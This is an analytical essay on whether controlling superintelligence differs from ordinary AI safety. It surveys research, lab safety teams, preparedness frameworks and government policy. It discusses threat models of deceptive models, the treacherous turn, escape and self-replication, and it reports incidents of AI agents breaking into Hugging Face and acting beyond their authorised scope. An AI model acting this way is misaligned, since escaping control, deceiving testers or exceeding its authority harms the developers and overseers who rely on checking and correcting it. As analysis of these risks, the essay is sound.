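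Several writers argued, against Drexler, that customers would want agents. In *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a series of posts from 2020, Richard Ngo distinguished training a system directly on a job from training it on many other tasks and relying on it to generalise. Direct training suits translation, which has millions of examples, but not running a company, because a chief executive's decisions may take years to show results and there are too few companies to practise on. Anyone who wants an AI chief executive will therefore need a system that can apply what it learned elsewhere. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued on commercial grounds in 2016 that a program that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person to act on its advice.

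Ngo's expectation has held up better than Drexler's. People now get translations from general-purpose models that also write software, and companies sell these models as agents. Many uses are still bounded in Drexler's sense, since the model answers a request and stops. Christiano's prediction about the economy remains untested, but he was right to expect a series of useful systems, each somewhat better than the last. Developers have been able to learn from the failures they saw in each version, though this does not tell them about failures a model would hide.

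### Known engineering for a new machine

Some critics accept that AI can do great harm but deny that preventing it requires a new science. Roel Dobbe's 2022 chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's system safety tradition, which holds that accidents come from inadequate control within a whole system, so a system can kill someone even when every part works as designed.

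Analysts who use its best-known method begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each command, they ask how it could lead to harm. A controller might fail to give it when it is needed, give it too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons a sensible controller might make that mistake.

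In Anthropic's office shop, for example, an analyst with no theory of the model's goals could have seen from the diagram that the agent needed to know what each item had cost.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe reached a similar conclusion in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argued that the field's technical vocabulary described part of what had gone wrong in real incidents, but that a full explanation had to include the people and organisations around the machine.

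Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this outlook to superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity, which took decades to transform society because factories were slow to reorganise around it. They distinguished a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argued that an AI will have to prove itself on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, and that an AI that followed instructions so literally that it would turn the world into paperclips would fail at that earlier stage.

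They proposed controlling AI by familiar means, such as giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They considered deception by AI an important engineering problem that developers should address throughout development and use.

Anyone who expects a treacherous turn will object that a patient agent would behave well on small decisions to gain access to large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object instead to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents, and that its methods are not the best way to find out whether such agents would have reasons to hurt people. Under that definition, research on this question would not count as AI safety.

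Engineers' method partly addresses deception, because it allows for a controller who has a false picture of what is happening, and a deceptive model would be one more source of false information. But unlike a broken gauge, a deceptive model might change its output when operators add a second way to check it. Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt, though these have mostly been people. Known engineering therefore covers more of the control problem than Bostrom's argument suggests, but engineers have little experience with an opponent that is part of the system and cleverer than its designers.

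Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on slow adoption has a more immediate weakness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so customers' caution could not have stopped them. Better isolation, which is an ordinary remedy, might have stopped them.

### Does talk of AGI draw attention from present harm?

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, complained in *The New York Times* that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, while machine-learning systems were already discriminating against people. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes her as representative of one side of a growing dispute. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticizes that editorial.

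Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, went further in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace much of the desire to build AGI to ideas rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They also accuse the movement of using the language of safety and benefit to humanity to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

The history of an idea can help explain why people hold it, but not whether it is true. Someone can reject everything the eugenicists believed and still doubt that people could control a superintelligence. But Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument, which begins much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's does. Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, they say, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that AGI needs a new kind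 of safety work, while Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Gebru and Torres therefore accept that the two problems differ, but object to creating the harder one. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that somebody would probably build superintelligence anyway.

The claim that one concern distracts from the other is easier to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into the premises that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to write laws for future systems, and that those effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown. This evidence is not decisive, since all kinds of interest in AI rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and present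 harms might have received even more attention without competition from existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison for individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

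The headlines about catastrophe did make participants think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If those headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows how the same headlines affected them:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12, not significant |
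| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 in May, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they corrected for testing so many, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It did not recur in June. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the June estimate, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as in May. The questions differed slightly, since participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

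These experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

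Crawford had complained about money and conferences, which the experiments did not measure. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

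Baum points out that when people who care mainly about the distant future decide what to fund, they compare AI with nuclear war and global warming, not with biased software. If they had not funded work on superintelligence, they might still have given nothing to research on discrimination. This argument doesn't apply to regulators' time, since the same officials may have to deal with both problems.

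Discussing present harms may even help interest people in the larger danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages stress jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the researchers work for campaign or policy groups.

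### What the labels mix together

Baum called the two camps presentists and futurists. Presentists start from existing AI and ask what it can do or how it affects people. Some futurists want to understand or build a general intelligence. Others believe future lives count as much as present ones, and become interested in AI because it might affect so many of them. Baum found it ironic that valuing all lives equally is a reason to oppose racial bias in software that courts use, but also leads some futurists to treat that bias as minor compared with extinction.

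He proposed a different division, between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could cooperate on policy and on research that makes any AI more beneficial. He thought emphasising near-term AI would often help, because researchers and politicians were more interested in it.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) also argues that the two groups need each other. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems could affect long-term outcomes, and people working on today's problems could benefit from the other group's forecasts. The two groups can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Bridging the gap* calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term borrowed from law. For example, someone worried about biased lending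 and someone worried about hidden goals could both want auditors to be able to inspect a model.

Prunkl and Whittlestone looked for the disagreements behind the labels. They thought the main tension might be between work on extreme but often speculative dangers and work on well-understood problems. Some disagreements are about values. A person who believes in helping the worst-off first is likely to study AI's effects on social justice, whatever they expect from superintelligence. Other disagreements are about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can do useful work on advanced AI yet.

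The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work productively on a problem so remote. He doubts that the work would be useful, so showing that AGI is dangerous does not address his objection. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the two labels had led people to neglect intermediate periods, such as the next five to ten years.

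These are good reasons not to classify problems by date, but they are not reasons to avoid classifying them by how general a system is, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, or by whether it could defeat the people in charge of it. Baum quotes Goertzel's hypothesis that creating a broad intelligence is "qualitatively different" from creating a narrow one. Language models became more general as they grew, which is evidence against that hypothesis. But two systems built in similar ways may still be very different to control.

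Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what the field of AI safety should include. They want a definition that explains why the field's parts belong together and helps people reduce harm. Their own definition, which covers all harm from AI, meets the first aim well because small and large harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it learned from.

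Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to judge which definition of AI safety would reduce harm most. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to do best because it rules out nothing useful in advance. They also think the focus on catastrophe encourages gatekeeping. For example, two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but only a team that relates its results to more advanced systems could call its work AI safety.

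They consider the objection that their definition would give less priority to work on preventing catastrophe. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it does the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it does not.

Their preferred community does well partly because they assume it can rank projects correctly. A real committee must compare discrimination, which it can measure, with a catastrophe that has never happened, and it may favour the problem it can measure. Two different problems can also belong to the same field and still need different responses, as broken legs and infectious diseases do in medicine.

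### The gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares made the most uncompromising case for separation. Adler explains in his review that they believe the central difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, an AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so whatever prevents it from trying must already work. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap. Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in advance, although they can pay for another attempt if a lander crashes, which would be impossible if an AI had killed everyone.

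Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could solve alignment if they could keep trying after each failure, as the pioneers of flight did. They therefore separate AI systems by whether people could try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Bostrom instead separated them by generality. Today's language models are general-purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not claim that they could kill everyone.

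Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, was more pessimistic. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but he knew of no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem can be solved. He concentrated on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to that would also work for easier cases. At the other extreme, people can completely verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. He concluded that people can make advanced AI safer but not completely safe, and that partial safety is not enough when human extinction is possible.

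This is a very demanding standard. Butler and Finelli found that testing could not establish the reliability required of flight software either, but people still fly in aircraft that depend on it. Even if some possible superintelligence would escape any control, the one people build might not. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, who distinguished "impossible" in the sense of mathematically proven to be so from "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had always meant the second.

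Replying to Yudkowsky in 2022, Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right the first time failure would be catastrophic, but disagreed that they could learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether their methods detected it. They would still have to judge how far the result applied to a much more capable model.

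Adler considers another reply, that developers might detect a failure early and switch the system off. But this plan must then work on the first attempt that matters. He admits he is torn, because such precautions seem like they should make the system more robust. They would if they failed independently, since three safeguards that each missed one failure in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But a capable opponent that can defeat one may be able to defeat the others in the same way.

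### The factual disagreements

Some of these disputes depend on how fast AI will progress, and the evidence so far is mixed. Burden reproduces an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, every 5.7 months until around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. Even such rapid growth is gradual enough for people to see many intermediate systems, but researchers could not tell from it what those systems would be able to do or how general language models would become.

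Gradual progress also helps much less if failures are hidden. Suppose developers upgrade a system ten times, and each upgrade has a 10% chance of breaking a safety method. If they notice and repair every fault before the next upgrade, the risk that the method is broken after the last upgrade is 10%. If they can't see the faults, the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most failures to be visible early enough to correct, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the most important one will not be.

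People must also respond to the failures they see. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind different opinions about AI risk, includes six speakers who argued that complacency and denial delay AI safety. One such argument is that people respond only to immediate crises, when it would be too late.

Finally, people disagree about how much power intelligence would give a machine. Adler reports that Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic risk, completely agrees that an AI system will probably escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage, but doubts that it could cause human extinction. If Lee is right, people could learn from even a serious escape and improve their methods, but they would not get that chance if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an escaped superintelligence would kill everyone.

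## How do laboratories and governments divide the two?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work only on controlling superintelligence, while other employees continued to work on the safety of ChatGPT. This was the separation that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued for, but the team lasted about ten months. OpenAI has since divided its safety work mostly by type of danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and governments have tended to do the same.

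### Three teams for three kinds of model

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a technical reason for the new team. The company aligned its models partly by training them on human judgments of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI did not expect people to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. A footnote mentioned the danger that models might also learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

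The team, called Superalignment, planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the work. Other AI systems would help people judge the AI's research. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods could detect them. Soares and Fallenstein had warned against this kind of delegation. OpenAI hoped to start with a system that people could still check, but an undetected fault in that system could affect everything it helped to build.

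OpenAI wanted to solve the main technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. It would not count the problem as solved until its evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

In October 2023 OpenAI announced another team, Preparedness, to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. By December the company had three safety groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023). Safety Systems dealt with current models such as ChatGPT, Preparedness with new "frontier" models, and Superalignment with future superintelligent ones. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the plan, welcomed this division because methods that work on earlier problems will probably fail on later ones.

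The boundary was less clear in practice, because Preparedness also had to look for signs that a model might escape control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, "model autonomy", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each category, a model's risk could be low, medium, high or critical. These were the levels for autonomy:

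| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly tells it to |
| Medium | Carry out varied series of actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or complete well-specified programming tasks |
| High | Do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, escape from current security, or do AI research entirely by itself |

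OpenAI said that a model able to copy itself might adapt to attempts to shut it down, and that one able to do AI research alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Omohundro had raised the first fear and Good the second, and OpenAI now rated both risks on the same scale as hacking and weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

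These levels let testers assess a model without first deciding whether it is an AGI. But they measure ability, and how an ability becomes dangerous depends on the category. If a model can help design a weapon, the danger comes from people who ask it to, so the company can refuse certain requests or users. A model that can escape is dangerous if it tries to, so the safeguards have to work against the model itself.

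The commentary also objected that a company which stops development at the critical level has already built a critically dangerous system. It proposed stopping earlier, when further development could plausibly lead to such a system, and giving more people a veto. Under the framework, the Preparedness team did the technical work and an advisory group made recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders decided, and only the board could overrule them.

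OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version explained that the company had until then been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations, but that stronger models would need more planning. It tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and moved autonomous replication to a list of dangers that needed more research before OpenAI would track them in the same way.

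### What became of the teams

Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply with the rest of its research. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024). They said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

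Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. He and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was willing to delay releases for safety reasons. Later that month, Fortune reported, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards.

OpenAI changed who did the work, amid a dispute over resources and after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive. This does not show that controlling superintelligence is the same problem as making ChatGPT safe. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their companies, and that all three companies saw benefits in doing so. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to ensure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions. The dispute over computing power supports their concern about resources, but it also shows that a dedicated team can still lack them.

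OpenAI reorganised several more times. It created a "mission alignment" team in 2024 to promote its goal of making AGI benefit everyone, then disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this to TNW, which covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI said that its separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety.

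The two sides therefore agree on how OpenAI now divides the work but disagree on whether the team still exists. CTech quotes Brockman as saying the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. TNW acknowledged that this can put risk assessors next to the engineers who can act on their warnings, but raised the concern that no single team saw all the risks together. This matters for the control problem in particular because an agent trying to escape might combine hacking with persuasion and AI research. Someone has to assess its combined abilities, even if it is below the threshold in each area.

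### AGI as one step in a series

In early 2025 OpenAI also changed how it described AGI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

On the old view, developers could only practise for that moment, by treating weak systems as if they were much more powerful. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld for fear of malicious use. On the new view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, so releasing a model helps safety. The new view is close to what Christiano and Drexler had argued.

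The change was only partial. OpenAI grouped failures into misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption, and applied all three to present and future systems. But it still wanted methods that would improve as AI became more intelligent, especially for models "more intelligent and powerful than humans". It hoped AI itself could help align superintelligence, but admitted that nobody had proven this. It also warned against assuming that lessons from earlier models would hold for later ones.

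The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if models improve steadily, a safety measure that works on one may stop working on the next. A bridge can fail in the same way, carrying a little more traffic each year until a truck is too heavy for it.

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI complained that OpenAI had not made clear how fast it expected progress to be. MIRI also said OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions, which the company should take responsibility for proving. OpenAI had set itself a similar standard in 2023, when it said a solution would have to convince other researchers.

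In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assumed that a modest increase in computing power and research effort would not suddenly produce a far more capable AI system. They added that progress might still be very fast in calendar time if AI began to automate the research.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless kept a version of the old separation. They distinguished four sources of harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. They call it misalignment when an AI knowingly does something its developers did not intend, and a mistake when the AI does not know that it will cause harm. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might mistakenly overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. They left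 mistakes out of their plan because they expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them.

OpenAI and DeepMind both expected gradual progress, but DeepMind said much more clearly where familiar methods would stop being enough. Its threshold depends on what an AI knows and does, so a system could cross it before anyone agreed to call the system an AGI. The threshold may be difficult to apply, since developers often can't tell whether a model knew they would object to its actions.

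Shah and colleagues proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people oversee it. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company would with an employee it did not trust, so that it can do little harm even if training fails. These correspond closely to Bostrom's motivation selection and capability control, except that DeepMind did not treat capability control as temporary.

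### Several kinds of failure in one product

A company has to consider all these dangers together before it releases a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers the model's factual honesty and social bias, attempts to use it for harm, and whether it would deceive people or sabotage their work. Anthropic found little misaligned behaviour overall. It found more in certain areas, such as taking actions nobody had asked for when operating a computer, but not enough to prevent release. The bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's thought experiment could have used some of the tests for bias, but the tests for sabotage have no equivalent for a loan-scoring model.

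Different findings also lead to different restrictions. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, then began to release it two days later. Axios reported that the company would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber capabilities. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to stop developing such a model unless safeguards had lowered its score.

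Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The concern was the model's own unauthorised actions, rather than the possible misuse by users that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

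That was a decision about motivation selection, although the product was commercial and no one had to claim it was superintelligent. A model may exceed its authority because it puts too much weight on finishing a task, so the decision is not evidence of a hidden goal. It does show that a company can find a reason to stop before release, at least when the model misbehaves in a test.

OpenAI continues to treat superintelligence as a special danger in its public statements. In one post, it calls the risks "potentially catastrophic" and suggests that the whole field might need to slow down as systems approach the ability to improve themselves. In another, it promises to unilaterally stop further scaling if necessary, and says that broader interventions are also needed. A single company can't make the whole field slow down, so both posts lead to the question of what governments should do.

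### Does superintelligence need its own policy?

In its October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It also argued that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the worries were justified, because the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also funding some longer-term research.

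Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) gave a different answer in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they first drafted in 2016. They argued that governing a transition to superintelligence would differ in many respects from governing the AI of the time. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century, without trying to show that it was likely, and asked how this should change people's views about policy.

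Since people disagree about what governments should aim for, Bostrom and colleagues asked how superintelligence should change each person's existing priorities, rather than choosing one political ideal. They called this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a set of arrows that give a direction at every point. If X is the weight someone now gives to a goal such as economic equality, then f(X) is the weight that person should give it in the new circumstances. Suppose one official would spend 1% of a research budget on AI safety and another would spend 10%. Bostrom and colleagues would not say which is right, but they would expect both to want to spend more if superintelligence were coming. The method is useful only if the arrows follow some pattern, because if every ideology needed its own answer, f would just be a list of those answers.

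They gave several reasons to expect a pattern. The risk of human extinction might no longer be very small, which would give almost everyone a reason to put more effort into control. Developers racing to be first might cut safety research, refuse delays or avoid control methods that slowed their systems down. Superintelligence might help people invent a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity, and stopping its spread could require unprecedented surveillance and cooperation.

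Some of the reasons favour speed. If superintelligence could greatly extend human life, people alive now might die waiting for it. They also thought it might be better to develop AI in a way that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. Bostrom had used the same phrase for what a superintelligence might gain over humanity. This suggestion is itself dangerous, because although a government or company with such an advantage might prevent a catastrophe, nobody could easily remove it if it abused its power.

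The White House and Bostrom and colleagues disagree mainly about how much practice on current problems would help with general AI. Officials who regulate credit models learn how to inspect an AI system and punish a company, but not how to persuade rival countries to slow down, and they may have little time to learn that later. The White House's advice was reasonable if general AI was decades away and there would be time to change course. It was riskier if progress could surprise the government, and the government had no reliable way to rule that out.

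A later proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), would put the separation into law. It defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Governments would encourage AI tools that lack at least one of these properties, such as a chatbot that is general but needs constant supervision. They would impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine all three, and set hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

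This comes closer to Bostrom's worry than generality alone does, because a general system that takes no actions of its own has fewer ways to escape control. But companies already sell agents with some of each property and have commercial reasons to add more. A regulator would have to set a threshold for each of the three properties as all three increase, and defend those thresholds against companies whose systems fall just above them.

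### From the Bletchley Declaration to the EU's code

At the United Kingdom's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that "frontier AI" could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or unintended problems of control. It also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias.

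In the declaration, the governments classified AI systems by how much harm they could do, not by whether they were AGI. Their definition of frontier AI covered highly capable general-purpose models and also narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, so it could include a program for designing viruses and exclude a general chatbot of modest ability.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, only days after OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team. The frameworks covered frontier models as a group, so the summit gave companies no reason to keep a separate team for superintelligence.

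The EU has two sets of rules that roughly match the loan model and the company agent. Its AI Act classifies many systems by their use, and counts those that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

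A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lists deception, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control. Much of this list resembles the dangers described in *Superintelligence*, but the code applies it to models that companies already sell.

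In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's public summary under the EU code, and OpenAI (2026) says that it also covers California's law on frontier AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Companies thus had to report on loss of control, though the duty to assess this risk did not give them a method for preventing it.

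### Two institutes without "safety" in their names

The United Kingdom and the United States both founded AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed them in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

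The new names did not clearly place the control problem on either side. In Britain, the change moved the institute away from harms like the biased loan model, but the institute kept working on loss of control and announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The American emphasis on demonstrable risks fits the control problem less well, because nobody can demonstrate a treacherous turn in advance.

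Lin and colleagues would reserve the word "safety" for unintended harm. They illustrate how safety differs from security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. A checksum, a number calculated from the message, will reveal most accidental errors, but it will not stop an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Bob needs a code that depends on a secret key.

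Lin and colleagues class misaligned goals under safety because no one intended them, and their examples of attackers are all people or organisations. But a model that knows how its developers test it could behave like the attacker with the checksum. This would be a security problem in practice even though it began as a safety problem, so the British institute's name is less misleading for such a model than it first appears.

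The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions, together with unreliability and bias. The 2026 edition keeps the three groups and again puts loss of control beside reliability problems. This scheme groups an AI that escapes its developers' control with one that gives wrong medical advice, because in both cases the system has failed to do what people wanted.

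This is a reasonable way to classify causes, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because more testing helps much less against a treacherous agent than against an unreliable one. The report does at least treat loss of control as a separate subject within the group.

### "Super intelligence" in official language

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses a term the White House had set aside ten years earlier. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

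Despite the accord's name, these are ordinary methods of corporate governance. They suit Bostrom's principal-agent problem between sponsors and engineers. They may also help with the problem between engineers and the AI, if an auditor can stop a company from releasing a model that failed its tests. But they give the auditor no way to recognise a model that passed the tests deceptively. Days after the signing, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

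The United States and China had also agreed to talk. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

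Bostrom and colleagues had wanted countries to practise this kind of cooperation before they needed it. A channel for incidents could be useful whichever name the two governments prefer, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country may reach computers in the other. The disagreement over the name could matter more if the talks turn to limits, because a dialogue on superintelligence might cover the few companies able to build it, while one on AI could cover almost any product either country makes.
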